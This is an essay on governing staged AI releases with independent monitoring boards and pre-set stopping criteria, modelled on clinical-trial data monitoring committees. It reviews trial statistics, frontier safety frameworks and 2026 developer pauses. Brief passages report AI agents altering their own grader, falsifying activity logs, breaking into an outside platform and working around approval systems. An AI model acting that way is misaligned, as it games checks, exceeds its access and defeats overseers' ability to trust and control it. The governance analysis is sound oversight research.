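# Interim monitoring and independent pause authority for staged AI deployment

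## How trials are monitored and how AI is released

A data monitoring committee, sometimes called a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's results while it is still running and advise whether to continue, change or stop it. Medicine has used such committees for about sixty years. AI developers often release a powerful new system in stages, starting with a few people and gradually including more. One proposal is to govern those stages the way medicine governs trials. A monitoring board outside the product team would review the evidence at planned points in the rollout, compare it with stopping criteria written in advance, and have the power to halt the expansion. Whether this could work depends largely on how trial monitoring and staged AI release operate today.

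### The committee and its charter

The formal idea of a data monitoring committee dates from 1967, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which will replace the 2006 version once final. That year, outside advisers to the National Heart Institute recommended a standing committee to review accumulating results in large trials. They reasoned that someone had to watch the results to protect patients, but that the people who designed and ran the trial could not be fully objective about them. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness.

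The sponsor, meaning the company or institution responsible for the trial, generally appoints the committee's members. Most are clinicians in the relevant specialty or people who know how trials run, and at least one is a biostatistician. A trial with unusually high risks may add an ethicist. Members are paid for their service but should have no other continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against choosing people with known strong views on the treatment. The committee described in *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the protocol of a trial on stopping antibiotics, has only two clinicians and a statistician, none of whom helped to design the study.

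Each committee works under a written charter that sets out the questions it will address, the recommendations it can make, the dates or patient numbers at which it will meet, the data it will receive and who may attend. These planned reviews are called interim looks. The ATHENIAN charter has three, after 40, 100 and 200 patients have completed the study. The FDA wants every member to have agreed to the charter before the first look, and ideally before the first patient enrols. It also wants the charter to bar the committee from redesigning the trial after seeing the results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline on writing trial protocols, says that a protocol should describe the committee's make-up, role and independence, or explain why the trial has no committee.

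Unlike the sponsor and the investigators, the committee sees results by treatment group. It needs that comparison because many harms a drug can cause also occur without it. Some older patients in any trial will have heart attacks, for example, so the committee can learn very little about the drug from individual cases and far more from a higher heart attack rate among treated patients than in the control group.

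The others do not see interim results because early results are unstable and people act on them. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, warned that investigators who keep hearing interim results may change their behaviour, especially when a difference is interesting but not yet significant. A leak could also upset equipoise, the honest uncertainty among experts that justifies giving different patients different treatments. A sponsor that has not seen the results can also alter the trial in response to outside news without raising the suspicion that those results guided the change. The committee therefore discusses the treatment comparison in a closed session with only the statistician who prepared it, and discusses recruitment, dropouts and data quality in an open session that the sponsor can attend.

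Afterwards the committee usually recommends continuing the trial, but it can also recommend changing, suspending or ending it. The sponsor then decides what to do. In the ATHENIAN trial, the steering committee, which supervises the study, learns only whether the monitors favour continuing or stopping, not the figures behind their advice.

### Why the criteria come first

A stopping criterion is a rule, set before the evidence comes in, that states which result should lead to a halt. It refers to an endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures, such as death or tumour shrinkage. Many trialists once worked without such a rule, looking at the data from time to time and stopping when something seemed wrong. Of 40 cancer trials in a survey that Pocock reported, 33 had analysed results midway. Of the 38 trials with an answer to a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

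The trouble with this is statistical. Suppose that two treatments are equally good. A single test at the conventional 5% level will still find a "significant" difference one time in twenty, by chance. Every further look gives chance another opportunity. Pocock calculated how the risk of at least one false alarm grows when a trial's organisers test at the 5% level at equally spaced points:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Level to use at each look to keep the overall chance at 5% |
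|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five separate experiments would give a risk of about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure for five looks at one trial is lower because each look includes the data from the looks before it. It never stops rising, though: at a thousand looks it is 53%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. A company watching a live dashboard of user complaints, and ready to react to any bad week, is somewhere far down that table. (Readers may meet a higher number for five looks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, has 19%, which is Pocock's figure for ten; *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* has 14%.)

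The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, as in the right-hand column, but this only works if the organisers fix the number of looks beforehand. Pocock gave the example of a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The difference was significant at 5% on an ordinary test, but not at the 1.6% level required for five looks, and Pocock judged the result "interesting but inconclusive".

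Criteria for stopping a trial for harm tend to be looser than those for stopping for benefit, since the FDA considers it usually right to require less proof to protect people than to declare success. The criteria also need not be mechanical. The protocol in *An evaluation of a combined psychological and parenting intervention for HIV-positive women* has a benchmark of three standard errors on a major endpoint, but only as a level that "may be needed" to justify stopping. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 370 tests. The monitors also weigh side effects and evidence from other trials. Pocock also expected the final judgement to be partly subjective, with the statistics as a primary factor.

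The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is an example of monitoring that worked. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had been prescribing drugs to suppress those beats. The trial tested whether suppression saved lives. *Preliminary report* (1989) records that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. Maloney (1989) described the monitoring board's surprise at these numbers in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. An independent group of statisticians agreed that the numbers were significant, and the investigators dropped both drugs from the trial. NEJM Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients taking the drugs and 26 among 743 taking a placebo.

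Both drugs were already on the market, and their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but this was a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome standing in for the one that mattered, and it wrongly suggested that the drugs helped patients. An individual doctor could not easily have noticed the harm, because heart patients die on placebo too. Detecting it required a comparison group and someone with permission to see the results.

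### The steps of an AI release

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system to successively larger or less restricted groups, and deciding before each step whether to proceed. OpenAI made the approach well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. The company cited the risk of misuse and published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Each version was free to download, so OpenAI could not recall it after release and could only delay the next one.

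Release stages today mostly determine who may use a model and on what terms. In *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, distinguishes closed development, restricted access through the developer's own servers, and open access. It asks developers to revisit the guidance at every stage of a phased rollout. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a simpler sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment. In practice, releases involve more steps than either scheme includes, and developers may skip or combine steps.

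Staged deployment often begins with internal use, in which a developer's own employees work with the model under close observation. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

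Selected testers try the model after the staff or alongside them. They may be security specialists who try to break the safeguards, or research groups that examine the model's behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

The next stage is limited access, in which real customers use the system but the developer chooses which ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that it went first to select cybersecurity and enterprise customers, and *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that access was initially limited to businesses. A day later, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT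 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that it was reaching Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans. Other paying users and outside programmers were due to get access within about a week, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026).

That is a very different pace from medicine's. The first two meetings of the ATHENIAN committee were more than two years apart. The FDA doubts that a committee is much use in a trial that enrols patients quickly and follows them briefly, unless the sponsor builds in pauses, for instance before each dose increase. An AI rollout that takes a week would need similar pauses for a board to have anything to review.

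A developer can also widen access by sending a growing share of users' requests to the new model and the rest to the old one. Software firms do this routinely, and users may not know. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra疑已灰度内测* (2026), a Chinese news report, some users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex noticed in early November 2026 that about 19.8% of their requests had gone to an unannounced model, GPT-6.2 Astra, although the menu still showed the older one. OpenAI had not confirmed a test at that point.

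General release opens the system to anyone who accepts the terms, often for a fee. GPT-6.2 Astra reached this step later that month, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced it for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the OpenAI API. The model still runs on machines the developer controls.

Publishing open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, ends that control because anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. Partnership on AI notes that the original developer then has no effective way to shut down what other people build. Many developers never publish their weights, while others skip the earlier stages of release and publish them directly.

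### Criteria and authority

The proposed monitoring board would have both stopping criteria and pause authority, which can exist separately. Stopping criteria specify what evidence should lead to a halt. Pause authority is the recognised power to impose a halt, rather than only advise one.

In clinical trials, the monitoring committee applies the stopping criteria, but the sponsor keeps the authority to stop the trial. Some committees have few numerical criteria to apply. Under *Early use of levosimendan to improve survival and neurological outcomes*, the protocol of a cardiac arrest trial, the monitors review safety after every 15 patients and may recommend stopping over "clinically important safety concerns". The protocol includes no formal interim test of whether the drug works.

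AI companies have examples of a criterion without an outside authority, and of something closer to authority without a criterion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, contains a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had met this threshold, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Meeting the threshold required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged both the threshold and the response. In the July 2026 pause during internal use, by contrast, the company used its authority to respond to failures that its tests had not been built to catch.

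Arguing for written criteria therefore does not establish the need for an independent board, and a board with real power could still lack an agreed rule for using it. A board that could halt a rollout on its own would also have more power than the medical boards it is modeled on, which can only advise.

The table sets the main features of a monitored trial beside their nearest counterparts in an AI release.

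| Feature of a trial | Nearest counterpart in an AI release | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control group on a placebo or the existing treatment | Holdout group: users or regions deliberately left on the old system | Absent unless the developer plans for it |
| Endpoint named in the protocol, such as death | Test scores, incident reports, usage data | No standard measure of harm |
| Fixed product, with the same drug and planned doses throughout | A model that the developer can update or replace mid-rollout | The product may change between looks |
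| Enrolled subjects, who normally give consent | Users who accept terms of service, and other people whom the system affects | No enrolment and no trial-style consent |
| Independent committee with a charter | Internal safety teams, outside assessors, and board-level bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No settled equivalent |

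## The case for an independent board with stopping criteria set in advance

By the time a product is ready to launch, the people who built it are poorly placed to decide how much harm is too much. They have announced a date, customers are waiting, and most bad results have a possible innocent explanation. The users who complained may have been unusual, the test may have been poor, or next week's update may fix the problem. Any of these could be true, so a team that sets its standard after seeing the results can usually find one that lets the launch continue. If the team wrote down months earlier that it would halt if dangerous answers rose by a certain amount, it must either halt or explain why it changed its mind.

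*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two older practices. Medical researchers register what a trial will count as a success before it starts, because otherwise "the pass mark moves to wherever the result landed". Stock exchanges fix in advance the fall in prices that will stop trading, so that nobody has to make that decision in a panic. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that such rules still leave room for judgement, because someone has to choose the threshold, measure the outcome and confirm that the result has crossed it. A threshold that is too low disrupts safe work, and one that is too high allows dangerous work to continue.

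The argument for outsiders is that developers have an incentive not to pause. A developer that halts a launch loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, while much of the harm from continuing would fall on other people. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the books of the energy company Enron while Enron was paying it millions. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after the US regulator let Boeing check much of the aircraft itself.

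AI developers still mostly judge themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the published safety policies of 12 developers and finds that only three have a board-level risk committee. At most of the others, the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. OpenAI is one of the three, and its directors can reverse management's decisions. That moves the decision away from the product team but keeps it within the company.

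Staging the release limits how many people a mistake can affect before anyone reviews it. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million users and a new version seriously harms one user in 10,000 during its first two weeks. If everyone gets the new version at once, it harms 20,000 people before a review at the end of week two. If only 1% of users get it, it harms 200. But a small stage reveals less about rare harms. A harm that affects one user in a million would produce about two cases among those first 2 million people, and the board could easily miss both.

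### A supervisor who can stop a release

*Who Can Say No?* is the most detailed recent argument for giving an outsider the power to halt. It appeared in October 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

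Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and has cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three advantages that these evaluators would lack, even with a desk in the building and the right to publish. The bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in a sequence everyone knows beforehand. The supervisor can also act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

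One proposal would place a supervisory team inside each laboratory, paid from a fund that all participating laboratories contribute to. The team would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the company's directors and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short, published list. The suggested list covers starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment).

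A contract between the laboratory and the supervisor would need further rules:

- **Evidence and duration.** The contract states what evidence a stop requires and how long the stop lasts.
- **Emergencies.** The supervisor can impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent body can extend it.
- **Appeal.** The laboratory has a fast right of appeal.
- **Overrides.** The supervisor publishes every override, with the name of the person responsible and the reason.
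- **Decisions not to act.** The supervisor records these too, and someone else reviews them.
- **Independence and access.** Supervisors serve fixed terms, declare their interests and wait before taking a job at the laboratory. They publish every limit on what they may see.

The rule on decisions not to act comes from banking. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. If a board reported only its halts, outsiders could not tell whether in other cases it had examined the evidence and found no reason to halt or had avoided a confrontation.

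Rosenbacke and colleagues mostly list what a contract must settle. They do not propose a standard of evidence, a number of days for an emergency stop or a deadline for appeals. For now they ask laboratories only to publish who holds which powers, including whether anyone has used or tested a stop. The binding version would take effect once a set number of laboratories had signed, because a laboratory bound on its own could lose years of work while its competitors carried on. They also expect that a company facing a very costly stop might leave the contract, so they think lasting oversight will need legislation.

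The paper's appendix lists fifty older mechanisms for saying no, from the football referee to the Roman veto, with the caveat that each was built to work within one country, on something slower than advanced AI, and against risks that people could describe beforehand and mostly undo. Peer review is too slow for AI, and a bank supervisor's authority ends at the border. Nobody can recall published model weights the way a carmaker recalls a car. A checklist fails if the system being checked can read it and plan around it.

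The last problem has no real equivalent in medicine because an AI agent, unlike a drug, can behave differently when it is in a trial. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the program that was grading them and falsified their own activity logs. In the same incident, engineers had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit two months later. A board would need evidence that the model could not tamper with, and it might need more time than a fast rollout allows.

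### Trial phases for hospital AI

The fifty mechanisms include the advance registration of trials but not the data monitoring committee. The closest borrowing from trials is in medicine itself, where researchers have been adapting the phases of drug testing to AI for several years. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed an early version. A newer one, by Jacqueline You and colleagues, appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2025. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe its four phases:

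| Phase | What the hospital does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Runs the tool on old records, or in a "silent mode" that hides its output from clinicians and patients | A language model reads past notes to find patients eligible for a trial |
| 2. Efficacy | Runs it on live data with little or no effect on care, and sets thresholds for monitoring | A model predicts emergency admissions, but staff do not see the predictions |
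| 3. Effectiveness | Uses it in several settings and compares it with existing care | Software drafts notes from consultations, and evaluators compare them with notes that clinicians wrote |
| 4. Monitoring | Watches for declining accuracy, harm and unfairness, and updates or withdraws the tool | Staff comments on why they overrode an alert help to reveal faults |

For much of the first two phases, the tool works on real cases but cannot affect anyone's treatment. A chatbot developer could similarly run a new model on copies of real requests without showing users the answers. That would reveal many bad answers before users saw them, although it would not show how people react to the answers or what they do next. The main gap, at least in Anbil and Khot's account, is that the hospital's own implementation team evaluates the tool, rather than an outside board.

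Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose building some of the halts into software. Their "Clinical Harness" would sit between a hospital's AI tools and its patients and check each use. The hospital would first register each tool's intended patients, limits and known failures. If a tool for spotting osteoporosis on CT scans received a scan made with settings outside the range the tool was tested on, the harness would block that use.

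The harness could also restrict or suspend a tool, or require the hospital to validate it again, if clinicians kept overruling it, its accuracy drifted, it worked worse for one group of patients or a safety event occurred. Every safeguard needs a defined trigger and response, a named owner and an entry in the log. Moving a tool to the next phase requires acceptance criteria set in advance, a rollback procedure and a record of unresolved risks, so success in silent mode alone does not qualify a tool for live use.

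This is much closer to a stopping criterion than a general promise to monitor is. A software block also takes effect immediately, without a committee having to meet. But nobody has yet tested Xu and colleagues' design as a whole, and they give no figures for how much drift or how many overrides should lead to suspension. Those figures are difficult to set, and whoever sets them effectively decides when to suspend the system.

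Monitoring boards sometimes oversee AI when it is the treatment in a trial. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial at a hospital in Kochi, India, of a chatbot that checks on patients after heart bypass surgery. The researchers plan to enrol 800 patients, half of whom will get the chatbot in addition to standard care. A monitoring board will review the trial at 25%, 50% and 75% of enrolment, using definitions of AI error written beforehand. The main endpoint is an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days.

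The Kochi board has advantages that a board overseeing a general chatbot would not automatically have. The language model is frozen, and the researchers need further ethics review to change how the chatbot works. They assign the chatbot at random, so there is a proper control group, and the hospital can count readmissions.

Nobody appears to have proposed data monitoring committees by name as the model for AI releases in general. Supporters of the idea have to combine trial phases and suspension triggers from hospital AI with the power to stop from bank supervision. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend collecting evidence through the adverse-event reporting used in healthcare and transport, since many harms from advanced AI may appear only after release. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the methods used to track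 the side effects of drugs already on sale.

### What powers the board could have

*How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sets out the options for a company that wants such a board. To oversee releases, the board could write the company's release strategy, including which cases call for a staged rollout. It could also review the risks of a particular model, check the company's own review or commission an outside one. With enough power, it could delay or veto a deployment.

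The board's legal form limits how much power it can have. The company can close an internal board whenever it likes, and such a board can hardly bind it. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but the board still cannot physically make the company comply, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the contract could let the company's directors override the board if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. A board without binding powers can still publish its decisions, and its members can resign in protest.

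If the board needs too large a majority, or too many members present, it will tend not to act. If only the company can request special meetings, the board cannot respond to an emergency. The company might also withhold data, delay it or bury it in long documents, so the board needs ways to gather its own. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the company's other teams may check less carefully because they expect the board to catch what they miss.

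The main precedent for binding decisions is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts stay up on Facebook and Instagram. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of its members, recommends similar bodies for AI. It calls for funding that the company cannot withdraw, fixed terms for members, removal only for cause, and published reasons for decisions. The board has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta has had to follow its rulings on what to remove or restore. By the board's own count, Meta has also adopted, in whole or in part, about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations.

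Meta's Oversight Board shows that a large technology company can accept binding outside decisions for years. It is weaker evidence that a company would accept a halt, because stopping a major product halfway through its launch could cost a developer a great deal, whereas restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing.

### An illustrative charter

The charter below is an invented example of how the parts could fit together. In this example, the chatbot with 200 million users is about to receive a new version, and a five-member board is under contract. The endpoint, how often the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to someone at risk of suicide, is deliberately narrow.

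The rule for ending a halt comes from *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single centralised project to build very advanced AI. Under that plan, any staff member could trigger a short halt, but longer halts would need increasingly senior approval. Before work resumed, the technical team would have to present a safety case, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are tolerable.

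| Subject | Term of the charter | Main source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | 1% of users for two weeks, 10% for four weeks, then everyone. At the first two stages, an equal number of randomly chosen users stay on the old version. | Clinical trials |
| Endpoint | The share of conversations with at-risk users that contain a dangerous answer. At each of the first two stages, reviewers grade 5,000 such conversations per version without knowing which version they are reading. | Clinical trials |
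| Review dates | End of week 2 and end of week 6. The rollout cannot expand until the board has voted. Any member can call an emergency meeting. | Salini and colleagues; Schuett and colleagues |
| Halt rule | The board halts the rollout if the new version is worse and the difference is significant at the 2.9% level, counting all conversations graded so far. | Pocock |
| Unforeseen harm | Four of the five members can vote to halt for a serious harm that the charter does not list, and must publish their reasons. | Clinical trials |
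| Emergency stop | The chair can stop expansion for 72 hours. Only the full board can extend this. | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Data access | The board's statistician takes data directly from the company's logs. The product team does not see the comparison before the vote. The board publishes any refusal of access. | Clinical trials; Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Override | The company's directors can override a halt with at least the majority that the board reached. The board publishes their names and reasons within a week. The chief executive cannot override it alone. | Schuett and colleagues; Rosenbacke and colleagues |
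| Appeal | An outside panel rules within five days. The halt continues in the meantime. | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| End of a halt | The company presents a safety case and the board votes within ten days. If the company has changed the model, the rollout starts again at 1%. | *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* |
| Decision to continue | The board records its reasons, and an outside reviewer examines them each year. | Rosenbacke and colleagues |

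Suppose that at the end of week 2, reviewers have found 50 dangerous answers among the old version's 5,000 conversations, a rate of 1%. The board must halt the rollout if they have found 75 or more from the new version. On an ordinary test at the 5% level, 72 would have been enough. The board uses a stricter level because it looks at the data twice (continuous monitoring needs different tests). If the two versions were equally safe, the chance of a false halt over both reviews would be about 2.5%. That is half of Pocock's 5%, because the rule is triggered only if the new version does worse.

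The rule is less reliable at catching a moderate problem early. If the new version's true rate is 1.5%, which is 50% higher than the old version's, the chance of a halt at the first review is about 50%. Without a halt, the rollout expands to 20 million people. The chance of catching the problem by the end of the second review is about 85%. The company could improve these odds by grading more conversations or staying longer at the 1% stage. It could also set a looser threshold, as trials often do for harm, and accept more false halts. It has to make these choices before launch, when nobody knows whether the new version is worse.

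Once everyone has the new version, the board can no longer halt the expansion and would need a separate power to order a rollback. The charter also cannot list every harm in advance, as OpenAI found before its July 2026 pause. The clause on unforeseen harm covers such cases, but it brings back some of the after-the-fact judgement that the written rule was meant to avoid. Requiring four of five votes and published reasons makes the clause harder to misuse but slower to invoke.

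## The case for leaving the decision to the developer

Much of the developers' case for keeping the decision is that they see the evidence sooner. The board in the illustrative charter first looks at it after two weeks, while the company's engineers would have had it from the first hour. The logs, test results and model are all on their machines. They trained the model and built its safeguards, so they can often tell a dangerous failure from a faulty test, and they know which remedies are available short of a halt.

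Developers can also act faster than a committee can meet. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a few days of tests on Astra, then an upcoming model. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had the most serious level of hacking ability. The next day it announced a pause on all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

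OpenAI has set itself a strict stopping criterion in advance for suspicious behaviour during training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of one) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so doubt alone is enough for a pause.

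The other part of the argument is that some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science learned through gradual release as well as from theory. The company's July 2026 pause is an example. The model that staff were trying out could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI explained that a model working over long periods can also learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them. If a board had kept the model from staff until it passed every existing test, these failures would have gone undiscovered or been found only once customers had the model.

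### How a frontier safety framework works

Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or pauses, so they are not asking the public to rely on their judgement alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example.

The first step is to define a capability threshold. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. All the thresholds concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that slowly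 made some of its users more isolated would normally fall outside the framework.

OpenAI next evaluates the model with automated tests. It decides beforehand which scores would indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. It runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. Experts can then investigate further, and the company may bring in outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges from all the evidence, not the scores alone, whether the model has crossed the threshold.

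If a model reaches the High or Critical capability level, the company must identify a safeguard for each plausible way the model could cause severe harm and decide how effective that safeguard has to be. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

The Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the company's directors oversees the decision. When a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

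Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows much the same order. It sets "Critical Capability Levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. Under the September 2025 version, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before a general release. If its safeguards are not good enough, the company may choose to put deployment or development on hold, among other responses.

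Under these frameworks, as with a trial's stopping criteria, the company sets the threshold before it sees the result. But the frameworks mainly measure what a model can do before release, whereas a data monitoring committee tracks what is happening to participants during the trial. For a model already on sale, OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. The commitment does not specify how much evidence is enough or whether the rollout continues during the review.

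### How the promises have changed

Anthropic has made the clearest retreat. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The February 2026 version no longer promises this regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic now says it will delay development if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It argues that if careful developers stop on their own, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the new policy makes the pause depend on Anthropic's own judgement of both the danger and its lead over competitors.

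OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. If a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. This is like a clinical trial sponsor relaxing its safety limit because another company's drug is already on the market with a looser one.

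The 2025 version also removed persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations, because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

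| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with California and EU rules |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
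| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, but none yet for manipulation |
| If safeguards fall short | No deployment at High; halt further development at Critical | No deployment until further measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level |

The newer framework covers more kinds of harm and counts much smaller disasters. Its weakness is in the last row, where Tier 3 for cyberattacks describes almost exactly the same abilities as Critical in the older framework but has no explicit rule to halt development. OpenAI may approve continued development when it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

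The older rule still applies, because OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. But the explicit promise to halt development appears only in the document that goes beyond what OpenAI considers its legal obligations.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address the risk of manipulation better than testing before it. If so, manipulation is a natural subject for the monitoring board's interim looks during a rollout. But OpenAI has not yet set a level of manipulation that would trigger a response, and it describes its approach as exploratory.

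### What developers did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model only to approved organisations, to use in securing their own software (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). On June 9 the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

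This supports the developers' claim that they know what can be done short of a halt. Anthropic first restricted who could use the model, then what most people could do with it. A board that could only approve or stop a release might have had to choose between two worse options. Outsiders could also check part of Anthropic's reasoning. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

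OpenAI's pauses mostly concerned training, and each followed an incident. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

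OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. So the developer had access to the evidence first but had not been looking at all of it.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required. But the framework's rule for a Critical model is to halt development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards.

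In its defence, OpenAI had at that point found only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it did not conclude that it had until September 1. But OpenAI had written in May that, out of caution, it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By August 18, some training and testing of Astra was running under the new security controls, while much of the rest was still paused.

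OpenAI could reply that the new controls were the specified safeguards, so work that met them could continue. In that case, the company was writing the standard when it already had a model that had to meet it. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 it was still planning that update. An independent board with the same rule would at least have had to decide publicly whether "slow" counted as "halt".

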